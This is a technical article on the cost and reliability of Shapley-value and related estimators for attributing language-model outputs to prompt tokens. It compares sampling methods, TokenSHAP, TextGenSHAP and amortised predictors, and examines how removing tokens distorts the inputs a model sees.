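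Both guarantees limit the absolute error. A user might prefer a guarantee that each estimate is within, for example, 10% of the true value, but Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, note that achieving this is NP-hard in general. The voting problem helps explain why. An estimate within 10% of a voter's true value is zero only if the true value is zero, so it would reveal whether that voter can ever change the result.

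### KernelSHAP

In permutation sampling, each scored coalition helps to measure only two tokens, the one that has just joined and the one that joins next. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced together with SHAP, uses each coalition to learn about all the tokens. It scores a random sample of coalitions and then looks for n numbers, one per token, that explain the scores as well as possible. For each coalition, the empty prompt's score plus the numbers of the tokens present should be close to the measured score. In mathematical terms, KernelSHAP minimises

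$$\sum_{S}w(|S|)\Bigl[v(S)-v(\emptyset)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Bigr]^2,\qquad w(s)=\frac{1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)}$$

while requiring all n numbers to add up to v(N) − v(∅). This is a weighted linear regression with n unknowns. If the sum covers every coalition except the empty and full ones, the solution is exactly the Shapley values. KernelSHAP saves calls by using only a sample.

For "not too bad", all six remaining coalitions have the same weight, and the regression gives +27, +3 and −6, as before. The fit is poor. It predicts a score of 50 − 6 = 44 for "bad" alone, while the measured score was 8. Such errors don't affect the attributions when all the coalitions are included, but they make attributions computed from a sample depend on which coalitions were drawn.

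The usual budgets are small for a long prompt. By default, the SHAP library scores 2n + 2,048 coalitions for n tokens. For 300 tokens that is 2,648, or fewer than nine per unknown. *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* (Yang, Yin and colleagues, 2023) reports that budgets of 25, 200 and 2,000 are typical in research on text. With 300 tokens, a budget of 25 or 200 gives fewer equations than unknowns, so many sets of attributions fit the scores equally well.

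*Shapley Values* (2025) gives a formula for the spread of KernelSHAP's estimates in large samples. The spread is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of coalitions, so halving it takes four times as many coalitions.

### Choosing better coalitions

KernelSHAP usually draws coalitions in proportion to their weight w, which favours very small and very large ones. With 300 tokens, about 16% of the sample consists of coalitions with exactly one token present or exactly one absent. Musco and Witter found that this rule of thumb can be improved by sampling coalitions according to their leverage scores, a standard measure of how much information one row of a regression adds to the others. For Shapley values, this means picking a size from 1 to n − 1 with equal probability, then picking a random coalition of that size. With 300 tokens, only 0.7% of the sample then has exactly one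 token present or exactly one absent.

At a fixed confidence level, their method, Leverage SHAP, is guaranteed to bring the squared error of the regression within a factor of 1 + ε of the best possible with a number of calls proportional to n log n + n/ε. The resulting error in the Shapley values depends on how well a sum of separate token effects fits the scores. Musco and Witter measure this fit with γ, which is zero for a perfect fit and about 4 for one that is "not too bad". In their experiments, the errors of all the regression methods grew with γ. A prompt whose words strongly modify one another will therefore need more calls than one whose words act separately.

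Musco and Witter tested the method on eight tabular datasets, using decision-tree models for which exact Shapley values are available. Its error was about 50% lower on average than that of the SHAP library's optimised KernelSHAP. On one of the harder datasets, with ten calls per feature, its average squared error was 1.4% of the squared size of the true values, compared with 2.3% for the library's version. These figures correspond to typical errors of about 12% and 15%.

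A simpler improvement, paired sampling, made a larger difference. Whenever the method scores a coalition, it also scores its complement, the tokens the coalition leaves out. This cut the error by a factor of about four or more across the sample sizes Musco and Witter tested. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) explains that pairing works because Shapley values depend only on the differences between the scores of coalitions and their complements. Pairing removes whatever the two scores have in common, which would otherwise add noise to the estimate.

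In the table of joining orders for "not too bad", averaging any order with its reverse gives exactly +27, +3 and −6, the same values as averaging all six orders. When two tokens have a joint bonus, the one that joins second gets all of it, so averaging an order with its reverse splits the bonus equally. This works only because no bonus in the example requires all three tokens. In a real prompt, groups of three or more tokens can have joint effects, and then a single pair of orders no longer gives the exact answer.

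Fumagalli and colleagues compared eleven estimators using about 100 model calls per player, the same number that 100 joining orders would need. Their only text example was a sentiment model with 14 players. On it, Leverage SHAP had an eighth of the mean squared error of permutation sampling, and the best method had a twentieth. On the largest dataset, a table with 101 features, their own method, OddSHAP, also had about a twentieth of permutation sampling's error. OddSHAP uses decision trees to find groups of players with strong joint effects, then includes those groups in the regression.

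The squared error of permutation sampling is inversely proportional to the number of orders sampled, so a method with a twentieth of the squared error needs about 95% fewer calls for the same accuracy. If this held for a 300-token prompt, 750,000 calls would become about 37,500, but the comparison doesn't show whether it does. A game with 14 players has only 16,384 coalitions, few enough to score them all, and the features of a crime dataset behave differently from the words of a prompt.

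### What happens on text

Yang and colleagues measured how much attributions change when a user reruns the same method. They explained how BERT, an older language model, had classified 500 restaurant reviews as positive or negative. They ran each method five times with different random numbers and compared the token rankings.

| Method | Rank correlation between runs | Tokens shared by two top fives | Seconds per review |
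|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 25 coalitions | 0.04 | 0.4 | 2 |
| KernelSHAP, 200 coalitions | 0.16 | 1.1 | 3 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 coalitions | 0.37 | 2.5 | 33 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 coalitions | 0.63 | 3.7 | 123 |
| Permutation sampling, 25 orders | 0.84 | 3.4 | 184 |

With 200 coalitions, two runs typically agreed on only one of the five most important tokens. Permutation sampling looks much better, but its 25 orders require 25 calls for every token in the review, so the two methods did not use comparable numbers of calls. Its correlation of 0.84 suggests that a user may need fewer than 2,500 orders for a rough ranking of the words in a review, where a few words such as "terrible" tend to have strong effects. But on average, more than one of the top five tokens still changed between runs.

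The rankings became less stable as the texts got longer, and the decline was already clear at 20 tokens. Yang and colleagues suggest this happens because single words and short phrases can strongly affect the label. The number of phrases grows quickly with text length, and a small sample misses many of the combinations that matter.

Their results also show that squared error, the usual measure for comparing estimators, can miss unstable rankings. KernelSHAP with 25 coalitions had a mean squared difference between runs of almost zero, yet the rankings from those runs were nearly unrelated. When most of the values are tiny, small errors can reorder them. The low squared errors that Fumagalli and colleagues report therefore don't guarantee a reliable ranking.

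Shapley error on prompts for generative models has rarely been measured, because exact values are available only for very small games. *SalaMAnder* (2025) measures it for a worked maths example with eight expressions as players, sampling coalitions of each size separately. The error was 62% with at most 5 coalitions per size, 45% with at most 15, and still 12% with at most 25, although no size had more than 35 coalitions. This is a single example, but it shows that estimates can have a substantial error even when the sample covers most of a small game.

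For longer inputs, researchers usually check how well a fitted model predicts the scores of coalitions that weren't used to fit it. *ProxySPEX* (2025) tests this on 1,000 coalitions. Its budgets for fitting range from 2 to 8 times n log<sub>2</sub> n, or about 4,900 to 19,800 calls if n is 300 tokens. As the budget grew, the accuracy of a simple additive model levelled off, but that of ProxySPEX, which includes joint effects, kept improving. Good predictions are useful evidence, but they don't measure the error of each token's Shapley value.

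### Falling prices and longer prompts

The price of sampling is no longer a serious obstacle for someone who wants to study a single short prompt on a cheap model. In July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of its small model GPT-5.6 Luna from $1.00 to $0.20 per million input tokens and from $6.00 to $1.20 per million output tokens, according to *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on its developer forum. The 750,000 calls for a 300-token prompt would have cost about $340 at the old price and now cost about $68.

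The same price cut barely helps with exact computation, because each additional token doubles the number of coalitions. At a fifth of the old price, a user can afford only two more tokens. If prices fell by a factor of a billion, the user could afford about 30 more.

The number of calls that sampling needs also grows with the length of the prompt, though much more slowly. For a prompt of 3,000 tokens, a few pages of text, the mean share is 0.00033, and a standard error of 30% of that is 0.0001. If σ stays at 0.05, the user needs 250,000 orders of 3,000 calls each, or 750 million calls, a thousand times as many as before. If σ shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the length, as it does when each token is equally likely to cause a single jump in the score, the total is 75 million. Each call also processes ten times as much text. With 50-token answers, even 75 million calls would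 cost about $27,000 on Luna and more than $1 million on Claude Fable 5.2.

The increase is much smaller for a user who needs only a fixed absolute error because only the dominant tokens matter. The number of orders then stays about the same if σ does, and the number of calls grows in proportion to the length of the prompt. A hundred orders for 3,000 tokens would take 300,000 calls and cost about $4,200 on Claude Fable 5.2, or $108 on Luna. However, Luna's attribution would explain only Luna's answer, so a developer whose product runs on Claude Fable 5.2 would have to pay the higher price.

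The total cost also grows with the number of answers to explain. At $68 per prompt, explaining 1,000 answers a day on Luna would cost $68,000 a day, while answering the prompts would cost about 12 cents. Wu and Deng (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Token Economics*, argue that measuring each token's value by removing or replacing it is usually too expensive while a model is serving users.

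## Ways to cut the cost, and what each one gives up

Some methods score the same coalitions with less computation, without changing the attributions. The larger savings usually come from changing what the numbers measure, though they are often still called Shapley values.

### Storing and reusing work

Tang and colleagues built CaSh, a system that stores scores and reuses them. If the score doesn't vary between runs, this adds no approximation error, because a stored score is the number a second call would have returned. The result is still an estimate of the original game's Shapley values. To save memory, CaSh stores scores only for very small and very large coalitions. For 300 tokens, the coalitions of up to two tokens need 45,151 entries.

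Coalitions in a long prompt are rarely identical, but they often begin with the same words. Most language models read from left to right, so their internal results for a token depend only on the tokens up to that point. If two altered prompts begin with the same 100 tokens, the software can keep the results for those tokens and process only the rest. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) applies this to a game whose players are clarifications added after a question. The question never changes, so each call processes only the clarifications. Reusing results also saves computation when a prompt opens with long, fixed instructions.

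The saving is smaller when the first tokens of the prompt are also players. If each token has an even chance of being present, two random coalitions agree on only one token, on average, before they first differ. Permutation sampling allows more reuse because each coalition in a joining order adds one token to the previous one. On average, half of the tokens already present come before the new one in the prompt, so the software can reuse about half of its work on the prompt. For a hundred orders of a 300-token prompt, the model would process about 2.3 million input tokens instead of 4.5 million. The model must still write or score the answer every time, because the answer comes after the change. Apart from small rounding differences, the scores and the Shapley estimates stay the same.

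### TokenSHAP's procedure

TokenSHAP is a method for models that return only text. Horovicz and Goldshmidt describe these steps:

1. Record the model's answer to the full prompt.
2. Remove each token in turn, which gives n altered prompts.
3. Draw further coalitions at random. A setting called the sampling ratio fixes their number as a share of all possible coalitions.
4. Let the model answer each altered prompt, and measure the similarity between each answer and the original one.
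5. For each token, take the mean similarity over the coalitions that contain it and subtract the mean over those that don't.
6. Normalise the results.

The fifth step departs from the Shapley formula, which compares each coalition with and without the token. TokenSHAP instead subtracts one average from another, and the quantity this difference estimates depends on which coalitions were averaged.

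### With random coalitions, a Banzhaf value

Suppose every coalition is equally likely. For each coalition S without token i, there is then exactly one matching coalition with i added, and the difference between the two means is, in expectation,

$$\frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

This difference of means estimates the Banzhaf value. *Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) uses the same estimator to value training data and shows that no other way of drawing coalitions would make the difference equal the Shapley value.

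The Banzhaf and Shapley values agree for "not too bad" because no bonus in that example requires more than two tokens. The mean score is 57.5 with "not" and 30.5 without it, so its Banzhaf value is +27, the same as its Shapley value. The other two tokens also have matching values, +3 and −6. When a bonus requires k tokens, each token's Shapley value includes 1/k of it, while its Banzhaf value includes 1/2<sup>k−1</sup>. If a correct answer appears only when ten particular tokens are all present, each token's Shapley value is 10% of the change in the score and its Banzhaf value is about 0.2%, so the ten Banzhaf values add up to only about 2% of the change.

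The Banzhaf value also describes a narrower range of prompts. It weights all coalitions equally, and with a 300-token prompt, about 95% of coalitions keep between 133 and 167 tokens. It therefore measures how much a token matters when about half the prompt is missing.

Banzhaf values still have two advantages. Each scored coalition helps to estimate every token's value, and the number of calls that Wang and Jia need for a given error grows only with the logarithm of the number of players. Banzhaf values also tolerate noisy scores better. When Wang and Jia valued 20 training images several times, changing only the random numbers used in training, the average rank correlation between runs was about 0.86 for Banzhaf values, 0.04 for Shapley values and 0.001 for leave-one-out scores. The same advantage may apply to prompts, since randomly sampled answers are noisy too, although that noise differs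 from the noise in training a network. Anyone who uses Banzhaf values should call them that, because they lack the efficiency property that people cite in favour of Shapley values.

### With single omissions, a leave-one-out score

If the sampling ratio is zero, TokenSHAP uses only the n prompts that each lack one token. Let T be the sum of their scores. Token i is present in n − 1 of these prompts and absent from one, so its value before normalisation is

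$$\frac{T-v(N\setminus\{i\})}{n-1}-v(N\setminus\{i\})=\frac{T}{n-1}-\frac{n}{n-1}\,v(N\setminus\{i\})$$

T is the same for every token, so the ranking depends only on the score without token i. The leave-one-out score, v(N) − v(N∖{i}), also falls as that score rises, so the two rankings are always identical. The formula equals n/(n − 1) times the difference between the token's leave-one-out score and the average leave-one-out score.

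| Token | Score without it | Leave-one-out score | TokenSHAP, single omissions | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | 14 | 60 | +42 | +27 |
| too | 68 | 6 | −39 | +3 |
| bad | 44 | 30 | −3 | −6 |

The single-omission values always add up to zero, so some tokens get negative values even when removing any one of the tokens lowers the score. Here "too" gets −39, although removing it lowers the probability of "positive" by 6 points. "Too" ranks above "bad" by Shapley value but last in the other two rankings.

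This version of TokenSHAP also loses the main advantage of Shapley values over leave-one-out, which is that they credit repeated information, such as a date given twice. Leave-one-out scores equal Shapley values whenever each token adds a fixed amount regardless of the others, though words in a prompt seldom behave like that. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) therefore goes slightly too far when it argues that leave-one-out scores are never Shapley values except in a degenerate case.

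### What the TokenSHAP software computes

As printed, the algorithm would never draw a random coalition. It sets the total number of coalitions to the smaller of n and the sampling ratio times the number of possible coalitions, and the n coalitions that each leave out one token already reach that limit. This is probably a misprint, since the accompanying text describes additional random samples.

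Horovicz and Goldshmidt's example for their Python package attributes the prompt "Why is the sky blue?" without setting a ratio, so the result depends on the package's default. In one adaptation of the code, published on the model-sharing site Hugging Face for classifying financial news, the default is zero. The adaptation then rescales the results so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1, which gives exactly the same numbers as rescaling the leave-one-out scores. The official package may have a different default, so anyone using it should set the ratio explicitly and check how many model calls it makes.

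With a positive ratio, the adapted code on Hugging Face still subtracts one mean from the other, but like Leverage SHAP, it draws every coalition size from 1 to n − 1 equally often, rather than every coalition. The result is neither a Banzhaf nor a Shapley value. Coalitions that contain a given token keep about two-thirds of the prompt on average, while those without it keep about one-third. A useless token therefore gets credit for the other tokens that tend to be present with it. If the effects of 300 tokens add up, a token with no effect gets about a third of the total change in the score before rescaling. Leverage SHAP avoids this error by fitting a regression instead of subtracting the means.

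The sampling ratio is also hard to use with long prompts. For 300 tokens, a ratio of 0.1 means 2 × 10<sup>89</sup> coalitions, so the software needs a separate limit. The adapted code has a default limit of 1,000, enough for 300 single omissions and 700 random coalitions. When Horovicz and Goldshmidt compared their estimates with true Shapley values, a ratio of 0.2 sometimes added noise without much gain in accuracy. Random coalitions improved on single omissions only at ratios of about 0.4 or higher. Even for a 20-token prompt, a ratio of 0.4 requires about 420,000 calls.

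### The injected-word test

Horovicz and Goldshmidt tested TokenSHAP by inserting random words into prompts from Alpaca, a collection of instructions for language models. A good method should give the inserted words less importance than the original ones. The difference in mean importance was 0.033 for TokenSHAP, 0.019 when the language model Llama 3 rated the words itself, and 0.017 for random scores.

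Random scores contain no information about which words are original, so their expected difference should be zero. A difference of 0.017 suggests that chance, or something in the set-up, can produce half of TokenSHAP's result. Horovicz and Goldshmidt report neither the number of prompts nor a margin of error, so it is hard to tell how much of the remaining gap is real. A random word can also change an answer, for example if the model asks about it, and a faithful method should then give that word a high score.

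The test omits the most important comparison, which is with leave-one-out. Even a clear win over random scores would show only that removing words reveals something about their importance, not that averaging over many coalitions adds anything.

### Sliding windows

Naudot and colleagues propose a compromise between leave-one-out and the full calculation. Their method scores every coalition within a window of a few neighbouring players, keeping the rest of the prompt, and then moves the window along by one player. Each player's value is its average over the windows that include it. For 300 tokens, this takes at most 2,384 calls with a window of three and about 298,000 with a window of ten.

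The result is not the Shapley value of the original game. Naudot and colleagues prove this with a game of four players, a, b, c and d. The full set scores 2, the pairs {a, b} and {b, c} each score 1, and every other coalition scores 0. With a window of two, they get ½, ½, ¼ and 0 respectively, which add up to 1.25 instead of 2. Players a and c have identical roles but get different values because c is in more windows than a.

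In a prompt, a short window mainly misses effects that depend on distant tokens. If the two mentions of a date are 100 tokens apart, no short window contains both, so both get zero, as with leave-one-out. Naudot and colleagues tested a window of three on prompts that listed 4 to 10 symptoms and asked GPT-4.1 mini for a diagnosis. The values' similarity to the full calculation was more stable than that of leave-one-out scores, and the running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of symptoms. But a window of three covers much of such a short list and only 1% of a 300-token prompt.

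### Opening only the important passages

Another way to save calls is to find the important passages first and ignore the words in the others. *TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2023) does this for questions answered from long documents. It scores whole passages, then the sentences in passages that score above a threshold, and then the words in the most important sentences.

They also use speculative decoding to generate each answer faster. Many altered prompts lead to an answer the model has already given, so the software arranges the earlier answers in a tree and checks them all in one step. If one matches what the model would write, the software can stop there. Otherwise, the model generates its answer token by token, and the software adds it to the tree. This doesn't change the model's answers, so it doesn't reduce accuracy. It should help most with short answers, since long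 ones are less likely to repeat word for word. It also requires control over how the model generates text.

Enouen and colleagues timed the method on T5-XXL and T5-large, two older language models, using one A100 graphics processor. Each question came with ten passages, and the team sampled 100 joining orders.

| Method | T5-XXL | T5-large |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling of all tokens | 20.3 hours | 12.3 hours |
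| Important passages and sentences only | 1.96 hours | 49 minutes |
| The same, with speculative decoding | 1.10 hours | 10 minutes |

Most of the saving comes from the passages and sentences that the method doesn't break down further. These times use a 30% threshold for both. At 10%, the method breaks down more of them, and T5-XXL takes 4.2 hours even with speculative decoding.

Words in an unopened passage get no individual scores, and a passage can score low even when some of its words matter. Suppose five of the ten passages state the correct answer and share the credit equally. Each gets 20%, so with a threshold of 30% the method opens none of them. A passage can also score close to zero because one sentence supports the answer and another undermines it. Marking the words in unopened passages as "not examined" is more accurate than giving them a score of zero.

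Even for the words in opened passages, TextGenSHAP computes Owen values rather than ordinary Shapley values. The Owen value extends the Shapley value to players who belong to groups, which here are the passages. Ordinary permutation sampling can add words from different passages in any order. TextGenSHAP adds all the words of one passage before starting on the next, so it never tests a word alongside only part of another passage. Suppose one passage contains only the word A, another contains B and C, and the model answers correctly when it has A and at least one of the other two. The Shapley values are 2/3 for A and 1/6 each for B and C, while the Owen values are 1/2 for A and 1/4 each for B and C.

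TextGenSHAP also changes the score. When adding a word makes the model switch answers, the word gets credit for the new answer but no negative credit for the old one. A joining order in which the model switches to "Röntgen", then to "Curie", then back to "Röntgen" therefore gives "Röntgen" two credits. Enouen and colleagues chose this score because it doesn't require the probability of every possible answer, but its credits don't add up as Shapley values do.

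The scores can still be useful. Enouen and colleagues used them to reorder the passages a search system had found for Natural Questions. A summary measure of how many relevant passages came near the top rose from 84.2 to 88.5, although attention weights did almost as well, at 88.4. On a second dataset, MIRACL, the same measure fell from 80.2 to 77.3. They attribute the drop to the dataset's sparse relevance labels. When extra labels generated by a model were included, the measure rose from 84.5 to 86.4. These results concern whole passages, so they support the first step of the method more than the word scores. A user who only needs to know which passage mattered can stop after that step.

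### Exact values for a lookup game

TokenShapley, the method by Xiao and colleagues, computes exact Shapley values for a lookup predictor instead of the language model. For each token in the source text, it stores a hidden state, a list of numbers that represents the text before that token. To explain a token in the answer, the predictor finds the stored state most similar to the hidden state at that point and predicts the token that followed the stored context. A coalition scores 1 if this prediction matches the answer token and 0 otherwise.

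Suppose the answer token is "frequency", and the source has three similar contexts. The closest is followed by "frequency", the second by "pain" and the third by "frequency". The Shapley values are 5/6 for the first "frequency", −1/6 for "pain" and 1/3 for the second "frequency". The calculation needs only the order of the contexts and whether each one is followed by the answer token. With a single nearest neighbour, as in the experiments, its running time is proportional to the length of the source.

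These are exact Shapley values for a different game, in which removing a source token deletes one entry from the lookup table. The language model is not rerun on the shortened text, so the other entries keep hidden states that the removed token helped produce. A source token can also get positive credit only if it is identical to the answer token. If a source lists prices of 12 and 30 and the model answers "42", neither price gets any credit for that token. An instruction that changes the answer without appearing in it gets no credit either.

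The method works well for its intended purpose, finding the passage that supports a particular word. On Verifiability-Granular, a set of 197 questions with hand-labelled sources, it was 82 to 85% accurate across three language models, compared with 62 to 71% for an earlier method that also compares hidden states. The improvement Xiao and colleagues advertise comes from these figures, for which they reran the earlier method themselves. The gain was about 7 points over the results that the earlier method's developers published for two of the models, and only about 2 points on a larger dataset, QuoteSum.

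In one experiment, Xiao and colleagues removed the highest-ranked sentences from news articles and measured how far the log-probability of the model's summary fell. Removing the sentences TokenShapley ranked highest reduced it by 1.01 for Llama 3 and 1.33 for Mistral. ContextCite, which learns sentence scores from the effects of removing sentences, produced larger drops of 1.38 and 1.48 with 64 random samples. ContextCite has an advantage here because it optimises this measure directly. But the original game is also about removing text, and in this experiment a modest number of real model calls worked better than exact values for a substitute predictor.

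### Networks that predict Shapley values

Amortised estimation does most of the computation in advance. Yang and colleagues used a large number of model calls to estimate Shapley values for many training texts, then trained a second network to predict those values directly from the text. This network estimates the values for a new text in a single pass, and was up to 60 times faster than the usual estimators in their tests on two classification datasets.

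The second network predicts the original game's Shapley values. Its predictions can be accurate for texts similar to the training set, but they inherit any bias in the training estimates and may fail on unfamiliar texts. The network also gives the same answer every time, so users can't spot errors by looking for differences between runs. Checking its predictions requires running ordinary sampling on some new texts and comparing the results.

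Free-text answers are harder to explain this way than class labels. A review classifier has a few fixed labels, so the second network can learn what drives each one. Enouen and colleagues object that fast estimators of this kind, such as FastSHAP, need a list of possible outputs in advance, which doesn't exist for free text. Scoring the log-probability of a fixed answer partly avoids the problem, because each prompt then has only one answer to explain. But the second network must read the answer as well as the prompt, and learn from a wide range of such pairs.

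Training would also be expensive. Estimating attributions for 10,000 training prompts of 300 tokens, at 30,000 calls each, would take 300 million calls and cost about $27,000 on GPT-5.6 Luna or $960,000 on Claude Fable 5.2. A company that explains 1,000 similar prompts a day would spend that much on sampling in ten days, so training could soon pay for itself. If the company then switched to a new language model, it would need new estimates, because the old ones describe the previous model.

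## Removing a token from a sentence

No removal rule takes away one word and leaves everything else as it was.

Suppose a prompt contains a line from a leaflet, "Never give a child aspirin, because it can damage the liver", followed by the question "Is this medicine safe for a six-year-old?" The model answers "No". The table shows what each rule does to the line when "aspirin" is absent, assuming that each word is one token.

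| Removal rule | What the model receives instead of "aspirin" | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Nothing: "Never give a child, because it can damage the liver" | Later tokens move up one place, "give" lacks an object, and "it" seems to refer to the child |
| Padding or unknown token | A token for filling up short inputs, or one for words outside the vocabulary | Positions stay the same, but the token seldom or never appears inside a normal sentence |
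| Mask token | A marker for a hidden word | Positions stay the same, but the marker means something only to models trained with it |
| Zero embedding | A list of zeros instead of the token's embedding | Positions stay the same, but no real word has this embedding, and other tokens can still attend to it |
| Hiding from attention | A position that no other token can draw information from | Positions stay the same, "it" still loses its object, and the attention "aspirin" would have had goes to other words |
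| Filling in a plausible word | Another word: "Never give a child alcohol, because it can damage the liver" | Grammar and positions survive, but the new word has a meaning of its own |

Deleting a token sometimes leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning. For example, deleting "Never" from "Never give a child aspirin, because it can damage the liver" turns a warning into a recommendation. The score for "Never" then measures the difference between the two, although the user may have wanted to compare the warning with no advice at all.

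Someone who uses a model through an API can usually only delete text or replace it with a visible placeholder or another word. The remaining rules require access to the model's internals.

### Why a mask token suits BERT

BERT learned language by predicting hidden words from the words on both sides. A mask token usually replaced the hidden word, so BERT had many chances to learn that this token means "some word belongs here".

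Most current language models learned to predict each token from the ones before it, in text without mask tokens. Many have no mask token, so the user must add one the model has never seen or borrow a token with another purpose. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh found in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) that mask tokens made over 90% of the altered inputs abnormal for one instruction-tuned model.

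*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) still replaces words in prompts with a mask token chosen for each model, and describes this as standard for text. Masking is standard, but it is much better justified for BERT than for a model that predicts the next token.

Diffusion language models are an exception among newer systems, because they learn to fill in masked tokens anywhere in a text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the mask token of such a model as the baseline for Integrated Gradients, since the model was trained to treat it as missing information. Next-token models have no trained equivalent, and zero embeddings and padding tokens are also unlike the inputs they were trained on.

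### How much of a phrase survives

Removing a single word does limited damage, but Shapley coalitions lack half the prompt on average, so longer phrases are seldom complete. For a phrase of k tokens and a token i outside it, a random joining order completes the phrase before i joins only if i comes last among these k + 1 tokens. Each of them is equally likely to come last, so the probability is 1/(k + 1), or one in six for a five-token phrase, regardless of the prompt's length.

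The phrase is entirely absent with the same probability, because this happens only when i comes first. In all other cases the model receives only part of it. Under Banzhaf sampling, each token is present independently with probability ½, so the whole phrase is present with probability 1/2<sup>k</sup>, or one in 32 for five tokens.

| Phrase length | Whole, Shapley | In fragments, Shapley | Whole, Banzhaf |
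|---|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 1 in 3 | 33% | 1 in 4 |
| 5 tokens | 1 in 6 | 67% | 1 in 32 |
| 10 tokens | 1 in 11 | 82% | 1 in 1,024 |
| 20 tokens | 1 in 21 | 90% | 1 in 1,048,576 |

If a 300-token prompt consists of fifteen 20-token sentences, a Shapley coalition contains fewer than one complete sentence on average. Phrases stay intact mostly in coalitions that are nearly full. For a long prompt, the coalitions that preserve a given five-token phrase keep about 86% of the tokens on average. KernelSHAP draws such coalitions more often, and for a 300-token prompt it preserves a given five-token phrase in about a third of its draws.

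With deletion, coalitions that keep about half of the leaflet's eleven words include:

- "give child because can the"
- "Never a aspirin it damage liver"
- "a child can damage the liver"

The last one is grammatical, but it has nothing to do with medicine.

Shapley sampling keeps all five words of "Never give a child aspirin" in one coalition out of six. In one out of 30, it removes only "Never", which reverses the instruction. Under Banzhaf sampling, the warning and its reversal each appear in one coalition out of 32.

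Some tokens are only parts of words, so deleting one can also leave a fragment behind. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) studied a related problem by giving models ordinary text split into unusual tokens. Models that had only been through pretraining, the initial stage of learning to predict text, could not continue it coherently, but versions further trained on instructions did much better. This is mildly reassuring for users of chat models, although the test kept every letter of the text, unlike deletion.

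### How models react to damaged text

In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) measured how deleting tokens affected the accuracy of three BERT classifiers. Deleting one token lowered accuracy by 1 to 5 percentage points, while deleting about half lowered it by 16 to 26. On MultiRC, a dataset of questions about paragraphs that averages about 299 tokens per example, accuracy fell from 69% to 68% with one token deleted and to 51% with about half deleted.

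These figures show the drawback of averaging over many coalitions. A Shapley value depends largely on text the model handles badly, while leave-one-out tests the model on nearly intact text.

Some of the drop in accuracy occurs because the missing words held information the task needed, which is what an attribution should measure. The rest may occur because the remaining text is unusual, and the drop alone doesn't show how much each cause contributes.

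If strangeness depended only on the number of missing tokens, it would do little harm to a Shapley ranking. By additivity, one can split the score into a part that reflects the tokens' content and a part that depends only on how many tokens are present. The tokens are interchangeable in the second part, so symmetry and efficiency divide it equally among them. If strangeness accounts for 30 points of the difference between the empty prompt and a full one of 300 tokens, every token gets an extra 0.1 points and the order stays the same. The ranking changes when removing some tokens makes the text stranger than removing others. A preposition can then receive credit for keeping the text readable, even if it contributes nothing to the answer's content.

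Newer models tolerate far more deletion, at least on some tasks. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) removed words step by step from programming tasks. Early deletions barely reduced accuracy, which even rose by 2 to 4 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash after the third and fourth steps. When a harder version also removed an identifier that helped the models recognise the task, accuracy declined gradually and collapsed only once at least 80% of the words were gone.

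This is good evidence that broken grammar alone need not make a strong model fail. If the score is whether the program works, and it changes sharply only when less than a fifth of the prompt remains, Shapley attribution gives most of the credit to the words that are enough to identify the task. Those may not be the words that determined the program's details.

A model can also answer damaged text correctly by using cues that remain in it, without understanding the sentence. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) removed words from language-understanding tests and gave the altered tests to eight large language models and several fine-tuned encoders, the family that includes BERT. On tests that ask whether one sentence follows from another, models often kept much of their accuracy even with all the nouns removed. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found no link between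 this robustness and signs that the models had seen the tests in training. Their results on 368 new items, which none of the models can have seen, instead suggested that the familiar datasets contain shortcuts, such as function words that reveal the label.

A damaged sentence can also push a model towards a particular answer. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, measured this "missingness bias" by comparing how often a model chooses each answer before and after random removal. If removal were neutral, these frequencies should hardly change. Among other models, they tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on medical exam questions with up to 90% of the words replaced by the string "UNKWORDS". Across their experiments with text, images and tables, the bias was strongly related to the share of the input that was missing.

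Their remedy, MCal, leaves the model unchanged and adjusts its output scores. It learns one linear correction for each removal rate from pairs of complete and damaged inputs, so that the corrected answer to the damaged input matches the answer to the complete one. This takes little compute, and it often reduced the bias more than retraining did.

However, MCal corrects toward the original answer even when the words that justified it are gone, so it could also hide some real effects. It must apply the same formula to every input with a similar share missing, which limits this risk but doesn't remove it. MCal also needs scores for a fixed list of answers, so it suits multiple-choice questions better than free text. The improved explanations that Sridhar and colleagues report are for brain scans, while their language experiments show a reduction in bias.

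### The model's prior and the random seed

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) made the most detailed case against scores from unfamiliar inputs. Earlier critics had objected that a fall in confidence might come from the unusual input instead of the lost information. Hase and colleagues thought this objection too weak because, for one trained model, replacing the features is unambiguously what changed the prediction.

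Hase and colleagues' own objection is that scores computed from out-of-distribution inputs are "socially misaligned", a term from Jacovi and Goldberg for explanations that convey a different kind of information from the kind people expect. People expect a feature's score to reflect how the model learned to use that feature as evidence. But the model has had no data to learn from for out-of-distribution inputs, so its output on them depends more on the assumptions built into its design (its prior), its training settings and the random seed, which fixes its starting weights and the order of the training examples.

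Replacing a token with a mask can give a classifier an input unlike any in its training data. One example is a BERT classifier trained to label single words as positive or negative. To explain any prediction, the user replaces the word with a mask token, so every altered input is just that token. The mask token never appeared in the classifier's training data, yet every attribution depends on the classifier's output for it.

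For example, suppose two models trained with different seeds both give "decent" a 70% probability of being positive, but one gives the mask token 50% and the other gives it 80%. The score for "decent" is then +20 points in the first model and −10 in the second, even though their predictions for the word itself are the same.

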